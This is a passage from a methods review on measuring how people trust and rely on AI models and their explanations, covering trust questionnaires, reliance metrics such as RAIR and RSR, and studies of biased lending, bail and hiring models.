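A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strongly a person holds the opinion. Suppose each student's trust falls between 1 and 7, and students say yes at 5 or above. An explanation that raises every student from 2 to 4 changes no answers, while one that raises every student from 4.9 to 5.1 changes all of them. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a researcher proposes. This inflates approval in every arm, so it distorts the 88% more than the gap between arms.

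The bail question also mixes a student's trust in the model with her willingness to deploy it and her approval of the features she is shown. One student might believe that the model predicts well but refuse to deploy it because it uses race. Another might doubt its accuracy but still prefer it to an overworked judge. A third might have no view on accuracy and answer only whether the listed features belong in a bail hearing.

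A single answer therefore can't show what the misleading explanation changed. If the explanation made students believe the model was accurate, a court could protect its judges by publishing error rates. If it only gave the students nothing to object to, a full list of the model's inputs would help much more than error rates.

Separate items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), would distinguish these cases. The wordings below are suggestions and would need testing in a pilot study.

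| What the item measures | Possible wording for the bail study |
|---|---|
| Trust in the model | I trust this model's predictions about defendants. |
| Willingness to deploy | A court should let its judges use this model. |
| Approval of the features | This model uses only information that a court should consider. |
| Perceived fairness | This model treats defendants of different races and genders fairly. |
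| Satisfaction with the explanation | The material gave me a clear picture of how the model works. |

The researcher can still ask the original yes/no question first, so that the results remain comparable with those of Lakkaraju and Bastani.

Some evidence suggests that approval and trust are related but distinct. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured how closely people felt a system's values matched their own. The two parts of its scale correlated with trust at 0.64 and 0.60. Even at 0.64, the two measures share about 41% of their variation, so neither could replace the other. This evidence is indirect because the scale covers values in general and has no questions about a model's inputs.

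### A single rating

A rating from 1 to 7 shows how much someone trusts the model, which a yes/no answer doesn't. But people use the scale differently, and a 4 can mean moderate trust, mixed feelings or no idea. Random assignment spreads these habits across the arms, so they don't favour one explanation, but they still add noise, which matters with ten people per arm.

Asking several questions about the same attitude reduces it, because the errors in the answers partly cancel. Let $r$ be the reliability of one item, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If $k$ items are equally good and their errors are independent, the reliability of their average is

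$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

If six items each have a reliability of 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.86. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference in trust is inversely proportional to reliability, so a study with one such item needs about 70% more experts than a study with six. Recruiting those experts usually costs more than adding five items.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) write in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that researchers often create a question for one study and never use it again, which makes results hard to compare. They consider single questions generally unsuited to measuring complex attitudes. They used one only to check that their materials worked as intended, asking participants how risky a scenario looked.

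### Questionnaires

Researchers on human-AI interaction most often use the trust questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I can trust the AI" and "The AI is reliable", and the other five express distrust, such as "The AI is deceptive". The original statements refer to "the system", which researchers usually replace with their own term.

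In 2023, Robert Hoffman and other researchers published a shorter trust scale with eight statements, rated from 1 to 5. One of them is "The outputs of the AI are very predictable". Only one statement, "I am wary of the AI", expresses distrust.

Some of these statements fit the bail study poorly. A law student who has read six rules and seen no predictions can hardly judge whether the model is dependable. Another of the 12 statements is about behaving "in an underhanded manner". She may wonder how a list of rules could do that, and answer about the vendor instead. The researcher can drop or reword such items, but the altered questionnaire may no longer measure what the original did. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items, and note that researchers rarely test the altered version.

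*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses a version of the questionnaire about the explanation instead of the system, with statements such as "This explanation is reliable". In a study of misleading explanations, this change would make the scores invalid as a measure of trust in the model. A student in the true-model arm could rate the rules as a reliable account of a model she would never allow in court, and her high score would be mistaken for trust in that model.

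Questionnaires can also separate kinds of trust that a single rating combines. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item scale with statements about an AI's competence, benevolence and integrity. The attitudes underlying answers about benevolence and integrity were almost indistinguishable (correlation 0.97), but competence formed a separate dimension. This distinction could be useful for studying a model that is accurate but biased. A student might rate the bail model high on competence and low on integrity, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference.

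### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers have therefore reversed the scores on the five distrust items and averaged all 12 items into one number.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing chatbot claimed, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car approached a crosswalk without appearing to slow for a pedestrian. Participants completed the questionnaire after each video.

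A single dimension described the answers poorly, scoring 0.887 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted much better, and their correlation was −0.70, much weaker than the original figure. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the trust and distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring any.

Scoring trust and distrust separately or together makes little difference when the conditions being compared are extremely different. Average trust in the chatbot fell from 4.57 when it answered correctly to 2.00 when it failed, while average distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81, so a combined score would have led to the same conclusion.

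The distinction between trust and distrust matters more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. A student who has seen almost nothing of the bail model has little reason to trust or distrust it. Another student, who has learned that the model is 83% accurate and uses race, may have good reason to trust it for its accuracy and distrust it for its use of race. A combined score could place these two students at the same point, which would hide the second student's objection.

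The second dimension may partly result from the wording. People sometimes misread or skim negative statements, which can make those statements cluster together regardless of content. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think theory justifies the distinction. A researcher could test for a wording effect by varying wording and meaning separately. For example, "I would double-check this model's predictions" expresses distrust in positive wording, while "I see no reason to doubt this model" expresses trust in negative wording. If answers cluster by wording instead of by meaning, the second dimension is an artefact.

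Newer studies also measure the two separately, but they do not settle the question. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) surveyed people in China and the United States and identified groups with different combinations of trust and distrust. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, the two sets of items had a correlation of only −0.6. But their reliabilities were just 0.73 and 0.68, and unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

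$$\frac{-0.6}{\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.68}} \approx -0.85.$$

On that estimate, trust and distrust were close to opposites. The scales in the study by Scharowski and colleagues were more reliable (roughly 0.96 and 0.86), and the same correction moves the correlation between them only from −0.70 to about −0.77. Their study is therefore better evidence that trust and distrust are two separate dimensions. A study with 40 experts is far too small to settle whether they are, but it can report both scores with no extra work.

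### Satisfaction and fairness

Readers can be satisfied with an explanation and still not trust the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Its satisfaction scale includes statements that the explanation "has sufficient detail" and "seems complete". A misleading explanation can score well on both, because readers don't know what it leaves out.

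The scale has had only modest testing. At a research meeting, 35 people rated whether each proposed statement was essential to measuring satisfaction. Many were confused by the statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details, and the researchers excluded it when they recalculated agreement. That statement would be useful for studying explanations padded with irrelevant facts.

Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of conventional significance ($p < 0.08$). The bad versions were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. The test suggests that people notice visibly poor explanations, but it did not include polished but false ones.

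In a study of misleading explanations, satisfaction and trust should sometimes move in opposite directions. A student who reads the bail model's rules may find them perfectly clear and reject the model for that reason. Averaging her satisfaction and trust into one score would give a middling result, and disclosing the rules would seem to have had little effect. The satisfaction scale includes a statement about whether the explanation helps users judge when to trust the tool. A researcher who wants to compare satisfaction with trust should leave that statement out because it mixes the two.

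A study should measure fairness separately because people can consider a model accurate but unfair. In the bar exam study, a single overall rating would have hidden that irrelevant detail raised trust and satisfaction but did not significantly change most fairness ratings.

Hoffman and colleagues expect good, satisfying explanations to improve users' understanding, which should lead to appropriate trust. A misleading explanation satisfies users but makes their understanding worse, so the researcher also has to measure understanding. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to predict the system's output for new cases, say how confident they are, and give their reasons. In the bail study, the researcher could ask students whether a defendant's label would change if only his race were different. Trust scores can't show that a student who is satisfied, trusts the model and is confidently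 wrong about this has been misled.

### Written reasons

Free-text answers can reveal considerations the researcher did not think to ask about. They can show, for instance, whether a student wondered what the explanation had left out. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not say how they sorted the students' answers or whether a second person checked the results, so a reader cannot tell how much their summary of the reasons depended on their interpretation.

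A more careful procedure starts with a list of codes, written before anyone reads the answers. For the bail study, the codes could include:

- objects to race or gender
- approves because race and gender are absent
- approves of the criminal-history features
- asks what the explanation leaves out
- comments on accuracy
- objects to any use of models in court

Two people then code every answer independently, without knowing which arm it came from. Full blinding is hard to achieve, because a student who complains about the race rule reveals what she saw.

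Cohen's kappa measures how well the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two coders agree on whether a code applies to 34 of 40 answers, or 85%. If each applied the code to half of the answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70, which most researchers would accept. If each applied it to only four answers, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17, because the coders agree mainly that the code is rare and hardly at all on where it applies. The code "asks what the explanation leaves out" could easily have this problem, so the researcher should report kappa for each code, along with the number of answers that received it.

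Even if coders agree perfectly on the reasons students gave, those may not be the students' real reasons. A student may have approved because the rules looked professional and then written that the model uses relevant factors, which sounds like a better reason. Researchers can check stated reasons by comparing arms. If students who saw race in the material say that race decided their answer, and approval is much lower in those arms, the stated reason is believable, as it is in the bail results.

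### Trust in right and wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether persuasive explanations could preserve trust in an AI's wrong answers by asking 205 people to rate their trust repeatedly. They recruited participants from a US university and the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, but did not recruit professionals.

Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, on subjects including medicine, law, business and mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was right and the explanation valid in 10 "benign" tasks, while in the other 30, called "adversarial", the explanation supported a wrong answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, then said whether the rating was based mainly on the explanation, their own knowledge, their view of AI or something else.

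Fan and colleagues define a trust miscalibration gap for a question $q$ and a style of explanation $s$. Let $T(u,q,e)$ be the trust of user $u$ after reading explanation $e$, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the adversarial and benign explanations. The gap is the difference in average trust:

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))] - \mathbb{E}_u[T(u,q,e_B(q))].$$

A positive gap means people trusted the wrong answer more than the right one. The table compares average ratings grouped by what participants credited, leaving out the few who chose "something else".

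| What participants credited | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Their view of AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |

When people said they relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones ($p = 0.25$). They clearly trusted right answers more when they said they relied on their own knowledge. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who judge an answer by how plausible its explanation is cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

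The first row probably overstates the problem. Participants chose their reason after seeing the answer, and those who recognised a mistake would often have given their own knowledge as the reason, so many of the mistakes they caught would be in the second row. Across all ratings, participants rated right answers about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart, though not well.

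Participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones mainly on easy questions, where average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 against 4.53). In politics and history, they trusted right answers much more (5.00 against 3.71), but in biology and medicine they trusted wrong answers more (5.10 against 4.76). Fan and colleagues suggest that people depend on the explanation when they can't check the answer. That would explain equal ratings, but not higher ratings for wrong answers. The wrong answers may have had more convincing explanations, or been given to different questions.

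The researchers also varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. They report that wrong answers kept the most trust when the explanation resembled neutral, expert writing, and that flattering or emotional explanations generally did worse. Their ranking of specific combinations is much less reliable, because some had few ratings and small samples often produce extreme averages, high or low. The design allowed 126 combinations, and those with equations or proofs had few ratings each because they appeared only in mathematics and logic questions. They make up a third of the combinations but 15 of the 20 that the paper lists as most or least persuasive.

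The main difficulty with the gap is that the answer and the explanation change together. Benign explanations always came with right answers and adversarial ones with wrong answers. If a "framed" explanation uses a persuasive style and a "plain" one does not, the gap has two parts:

$$T_{\text{wrong, framed}} - T_{\text{right, plain}} = (T_{\text{wrong, framed}} - T_{\text{wrong, plain}}) + (T_{\text{wrong, plain}} - T_{\text{right, plain}}).$$

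The first bracket is the trust that framing adds to a wrong answer, and the second is the change in trust caused by the error. A gap of zero could mean that framing raised trust by a full point and the error lowered it by the same amount. It could equally mean that neither had any effect, because participants didn't know the answer and rated everything about 4.5.

The experiment may not measure framing at all. In the formula, the benign explanation has no framing strategy, but Fan and colleagues also say that both kinds of explanation used the same template. If they did, the style was the same in both, and the gap in trust measures only how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Similar trust in both would then show that people distinguished the answers poorly, but not that the explanations raised trust.

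To measure that, a researcher could show each answer, right or wrong, with a persuasive explanation to some participants, with a plain one to others and with none to the rest. The survey question would also need rewording, because it asked how much participants trusted the explanation, while the gap is supposed to measure their willingness to rely on the answer.

### When to ask

Asking participants how much they trust AI generally, before they see the material, can account for some of the differences between people, which is valuable when each arm has ten experts. In the study by Fan and colleagues, participants who strongly trusted AI at the start rated right answers 5.78 on average, while those who strongly distrusted it rated them 3.60, though each group had only about five people. The first group also showed the largest drop for wrong answers, to 4.61, while the second rated wrong answers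 about the same as right ones, at 3.65. High trust therefore doesn't imply worse judgement than low trust.

The opening question should not mention bias, race or fairness. If the researcher can ask it a few days before the study, participants are less likely to remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it.

Ratings after each case can show whether trust changes as people see more of the model. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell by 0.005 points per task, or about 0.2 points over the session. They also report that trust fell further after long runs of wrong answers that participants had "detected", but they counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. People who give many low ratings are likely to give another, so a researcher has to compare each rating with that person's average to show that experience changed their trust.

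Frequent ratings may also make participants more careful than they would be at work. The researcher can check for this effect by asking half of them for ratings throughout the study and the other half only at the end. Several ratings from one person require a different statistical analysis from single ratings.

**After the task.** Questions asked at the end have to be about the particular model. Fan and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI in general before and after the 40 tasks, and about 62% gave the same middling answer both times ("somewhat trust", "neutral" or "somewhat distrust"). A lawyer's view of AI would probably change even less after using one biased bail tool, however strongly she objected to it.

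The order of the final questions also matters, because each can influence answers to the next. For example, students who have just rated whether the AI is deceptive may start to look for deception. The yes/no verdict should therefore come first, followed by the written reasons, so that later questions don't suggest reasons to the students. The trust and distrust items can follow, then satisfaction and approval of the features. Questions that name race or gender should come last, on a page that doesn't let students go back and change their verdict.

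## Measuring reliance and the fairness of decisions

A lawyer can call a bail model untrustworthy and still jail the defendants it labels risky, perhaps because she thinks a flawed model is better than a guess. Questionnaires can't show whether she follows the model, so researchers need to record decisions to learn whether a misleading explanation changes them.

What people say about a system only partly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

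### Counting how often people follow a model

In many experiments on reliance, the participant answers alone, then sees the model's advice and gives a final answer. Only some of the common measures require the first answer.

| Measure | Definition | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of final answers that match the model's | No |
| Switch rate | Of the cases where the first answer differs from the model's, the share in which the person changes to the model's answer | Yes |
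| Over-reliance | Of the cases where the model is wrong, the share in which the person's final answer follows it | No, though a stricter version does |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial), for numerical answers | Yes |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the first two, as "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction". The agreement rate is the easiest to collect, but it includes decisions the expert would have made without the model. Over-reliance has the same weakness when participants don't give an answer before seeing the model's. In the bar exam study, participants who saw the full dashboard followed 89.3% of the model's mistakes, but some might have made the same mistakes unaided. The stricter version of over-reliance counts only cases in which the person was right at first and then changed to the model's wrong answer.

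A researcher who doesn't want to ask participants for a first answer can give the same cases to a group without the model, as in the tutoring study. The difference in error rates between the two groups shows how much the wrong advice increased errors on average, but not which participants it affected.

Weight of advice shows how far a person moves towards the model. If a judge puts a defendant's risk of missing trial at 30%, reads the model's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, the weight is

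$$\frac{50-30}{70-30} = 0.5.$$

The weight of advice is the change in a judge's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and her first estimate. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight can be extreme when the first estimate is close to the advice, and it is undefined when the two are equal, because the denominator is zero. For example, a judge who moves from 69% to 75% after seeing advice of 70% has a weight of 6. The researcher therefore needs a rule for such cases before collecting data. Even a weight between 0 and 1 doesn't show whether the judge should have followed the advice.

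Reliance can also mean handing the decision to the AI. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices. In the last part of the study, participants chose for each house whether to give their own estimate or let the AI predict the price. People who had seen explanations showing which ranges of feature values would have changed the prediction chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. Two other kinds of explanation made no significant difference. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, none of the explanations had a significant effect.

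This method would suit the bail study. Each student could choose whether she or the model should decide the cases of a batch of defendants she hasn't yet seen. She would then be acting on the question about deployment instead of only answering it, although she might also hand over the cases to save herself work.

### Correct advice and wrong advice, counted separately

An expert should follow a model when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, and a single rate can't measure both. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

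$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she adopts the correct advice}}{\text{cases in which she was wrong and the advice correct}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which she resists the wrong advice}}{\text{cases in which she was right and the advice wrong}}$$

In an invented example, a doctor judges whether each of 20 patients has pneumonia.

| Her first answer | Model's advice | Cases | What she does |
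|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Adopts the advice in 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer in 2 |
| Right | Right | 8 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer |

Her RAIR is 4/6, or 0.67, and her RSR is 2/5, or 0.40. In the other nine cases, she and the model agreed from the start, so nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on.

Her final answer matches the model's in 16 cases, an agreement rate of 80%. Her correct answers rise from 13 to 14. A researcher with only these two figures might conclude that the model had helped a little, and would not see that she gave up three of the five correct answers the model contradicted.

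A second doctor starts with the same answers. She adopts all six pieces of correct advice and gives up only one correct answer.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| RAIR | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correct final answers | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The two doctors have identical agreement and switch rates, although the second is much better at recognising the model's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. The second doctor meets that standard, but the first gets 14 cases right with the model's help, the same number as the model alone.

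*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two rates into one ratio, RAIR/(1 − RSR), which is the share of correct advice people adopt divided by the share of wrong advice they adopt. The first doctor scores about 1.1 and the second scores 5. But a doctor who adopted only 10% of the correct advice and 2% of the wrong advice would also score 5, so the ratio can't replace the two rates.

Researchers don't agree on names for these outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out three classifications, which use the terms "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" for changing a wrong answer to match correct advice. Raees and Papangelis found little research on whether these approaches are valid across different fields. A table of counts like the one for the first doctor avoids the problem because readers can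 compute whichever measure they prefer.

### What happened to the two rates when people saw explanations

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people from Prolific, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the answer of an AI that was right about half of them. One group also saw which words had most influenced the AI.

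People who saw the highlighted words adopted correct advice more often (average RAIR 38.9% against 29.6%, $p = 0.05$). How often they kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong did not differ significantly (RSR 69.5% against 71.9%, $p = 0.54$). Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with explanations and 4.45 without, so researchers using only a trust questionnaire might have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

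Schemmer and colleagues argue that participants did not simply follow the AI more often, since their RSR would then have fallen significantly. This conclusion is too strong, because the reported test statistic is compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten percentage points, roughly the size of the gain in RAIR. A significant change in one rate and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the two changes differ.

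*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them ($p = 0.515$), while explanations slightly improved the combined score for following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The researchers directly tested whether explanations affected responses to correct and incorrect advice differently. They found no significant difference, so they do not claim that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

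As in the Eurovision experiment, participants may have become attached to their first answers, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in both groups. They suggest predicting each person's first answer rather than asking for it, using data from people who did the same tasks without AI. The prediction would sometimes be wrong, but participants would see the advice from the start, as many professionals do.

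### How often accepted answers are wrong

Another approach starts from the answers people accept and asks how many of them are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* defines false trust this way:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people judged correct}}{\text{all answers that people judged correct}}.$$

Despite its name, this measure reflects judgements about particular answers rather than a general attitude. Over-reliance has a different denominator because it is the proportion of wrong answers that people accepted.

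The researchers recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. The problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers split participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

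| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, as the researchers define it, was highest among people who saw no explanation, yet they conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase it. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in every condition had limited knowledge. The one-sided argument made people accept slightly more wrong answers and many more right ones, so the measure fell.

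They also say that only the balanced arguments, for and against, improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this either. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points with the full trace and 20.8 points with the balanced arguments, compared with 6.2 points with the answer alone. The balanced arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most when a missed error has serious consequences. But each condition yielded only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference from the baseline is about seven judgements.

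False trust also depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If people behaved as they did in the answer-only condition but the model was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% instead of 47%. Researchers comparing false trust across studies therefore need to compare models with similar error rates or also report the two acceptance rates.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The next table shows false trust in each case.

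| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

The one-sided argument seems to have helped people who might have solved the problem. People who could not solve it did little better with the argument than with the answer alone, and more than half of the answers they accepted were wrong. Checking even part of an argument requires some grasp of the problem, and people without it can only judge whether the argument sounds plausible. But these subgroups are small and participants rated their own familiarity, so the pattern needs to be tested in a larger study.

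Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how valuable the explanations were. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases and the full traces in 56.5%, even though the model produced the traces on the way to its answers and a different model wrote the arguments afterwards. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

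### When following a biased model counts as accuracy

Every measure that separates right advice from wrong advice needs a record of the correct answers. Researchers can often obtain a good record for exam problems or diagnoses, but when a model discriminates, the record may contain the same bias.

Suppose police arrest Black defendants more often than White defendants for the same behaviour. Court records will then show more new offences by Black defendants, so a model that labels them risky because of their race will often match the records. A judge who adopts a label that matches the records raises her RAIR. If she rejects it because she suspects discrimination, the researcher counts her decision as a mistake.

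In the lending study by Goyal and colleagues, a participant who treated men and women with the same record alike would look less accurate than one who followed the bias. The researchers had invented the borrowers' genders and tied them to repayment, so they had to estimate each borrower's chance of repaying from both the real record and the invented gender. For example, if half of all borrowers repay on time, an applicant whose real record suggests an even chance of repaying would have an estimated chance of 40% if labeled a woman and 60% if labeled a man.

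A study of a biased model also needs a measure of fairness. Goyal and colleagues use demographic parity, the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, and compute it from the participants' final decisions instead of the model's predictions. A value of 1 means women and men had the same chance of a loan. Each participant judged only five women and five men in a phase, so a single decision can change their score a lot. Someone who agrees with every prediction accepts two women and three men and scores 0.67, like the model. Accepting one more woman raises the score to 1, so only averages over many participants are informative.

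Parity can also improve when a participant makes no attempt to correct the bias. A participant who reversed one prediction in five at random would accept 44% of the women and 56% of the men on average, which gives a parity of 0.79. Likewise, an explanation that made people agree with the model more often in general would lower parity even if it had no specific effect on their view of women.

The researcher should therefore compare overrides across groups. In the lending task, they should report how often participants reversed rejections and how often they reversed acceptances, separately for women and men. If participants reverse 30% of the rejections of women and 10% of the rejections of men, they are favouring the group that the model disadvantages. If both rates are 20%, they may just doubt the model.

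### The lending study

Goyal and colleagues studied whether explanations help people notice a model's bias and whether people then make fairer decisions. They recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific and kept 350 after attention checks. Participants did not have to be loan professionals.

Each participant reviewed ten loan applications in each of two phases. Each application showed five real features, such as the size of the loan and the borrower's occupation, along with either gender or university. Participants saw the model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay on time or late, then gave their own prediction on a five-point scale. In the conditions with explanations, a bar chart showed how strongly each feature had pushed the model's prediction towards either outcome.

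The researchers did not mention fairness until the first phase ended. They then told everyone that the model had failed the 80% standard for acceptance rates. Some of those who saw universities also learned which universities were associated with women. The rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code and race as the example. All participants then judged ten more applications.

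| Biased feature | Disclosure between phases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Model's bias | 51 people | 68 people |
| University | Model's bias | 45 people | 69 people |
| University | Model's bias and the link between colleges and gender | 48 people | 69 people |

The first phase measures the effect of explanations on participants who have not been warned about bias. The table gives the difference between participants who saw explanations and those who did not. After correcting for the number of tests, Goyal and colleagues treated p-values of 0.0175 or less as significant.

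| Effect of explanations in the first phase | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI as fair across genders (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men accepted | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

When the model used gender directly, explanations made people much more likely to call it unfair and less likely to say that it worked well. Yet people who saw explanations accepted fewer women, on average, than people who saw none. A researcher who measured only attitudes would have reported that explanations protected women from the biased model.

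When the model used university instead, explanations did not help people notice the bias, but still led them to accept fewer women. Participants' written comments suggest that explanations changed how they judged colleges. Without explanations, they relied on what they already knew, but some who saw explanations repeated the model's weighting as a fact about the college. They said that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to "a good college", even though the researchers had deliberately chosen colleges of similar rank.

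Accuracy rose in both cases because decisions biased against women were more likely to count as correct in the invented records. If accuracy had been the only measure, the explanations would have looked successful.

The participants who noticed the gender bias may not be the ones who followed it. Those who mentioned gender when explaining a decision about a woman tended to accept her or give a neutral answer. Some participants may have seen the bias and corrected it, while a larger number accepted the model's reasoning. Comparing each participant's fairness rating with the parity of their own decisions would help show whether the two groups overlap.

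**After the disclosure.** The next table shows how average parity changed from the first phase to the second.

| Participants learned of | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The gender model's bias | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |
| The university model's bias | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| The university model's bias and the link between colleges and gender | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.16 |

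For the university model, knowing about the bias led to fairer decisions only when people also had explanations. This makes sense because a warning that the model disadvantages women is hard to act on without knowing which applications are affected. One participant had learned of the bias but not of the link between colleges and gender. This person thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to spot a discriminatory prediction.

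The improvement mostly undid the harm from the explanations. Goyal and colleagues compared people who had neither explanations nor a disclosure with people who had both. Parity differed by 0.03 or less in every comparison, and none of the differences was significant. People who had both did recognise the bias more readily, but some were unmoved, including one who wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

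Two design choices make these results harder to interpret. Everyone received some disclosure, so no group shows the effect of practice alone in the second phase. The researchers also counted neutral answers as agreement with the model. According to the written comments, many participants who recognised the university bias gave a neutral answer or went along with the rejection. Counting those neutral answers as agreement could make the disclosures look less effective than they were. The researchers could avoid this by making participants choose between accepting and rejecting, or by reporting neutral answers separately.

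### The same advice with two different explanations

The lending study compared explanations with no explanations. A court worried about misleading explanations needs to compare how people act when an explanation reveals a forbidden feature with how they act when it doesn't. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) makes this comparison for decisions about individual people, so it complements the bail study.

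Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The researchers trained one model on gendered words and another on words relevant to the job. Both models gave the same recommendations and made mistakes that followed stereotypes, such as labelling women professors as teachers. One group saw the gendered words highlighted, another saw the job-related words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation. Since every group received the same recommendations, differences between the groups' decisions must come from the explanations.

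In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw the gendered words rated the AI as less fair and overrode it more often. Their override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of the group that saw job-related words. The extra overrides often went against stereotypes, such as changing a woman's label from teacher to professor. But these overrides were no more likely to be right, and accuracy did not differ significantly across the three groups.

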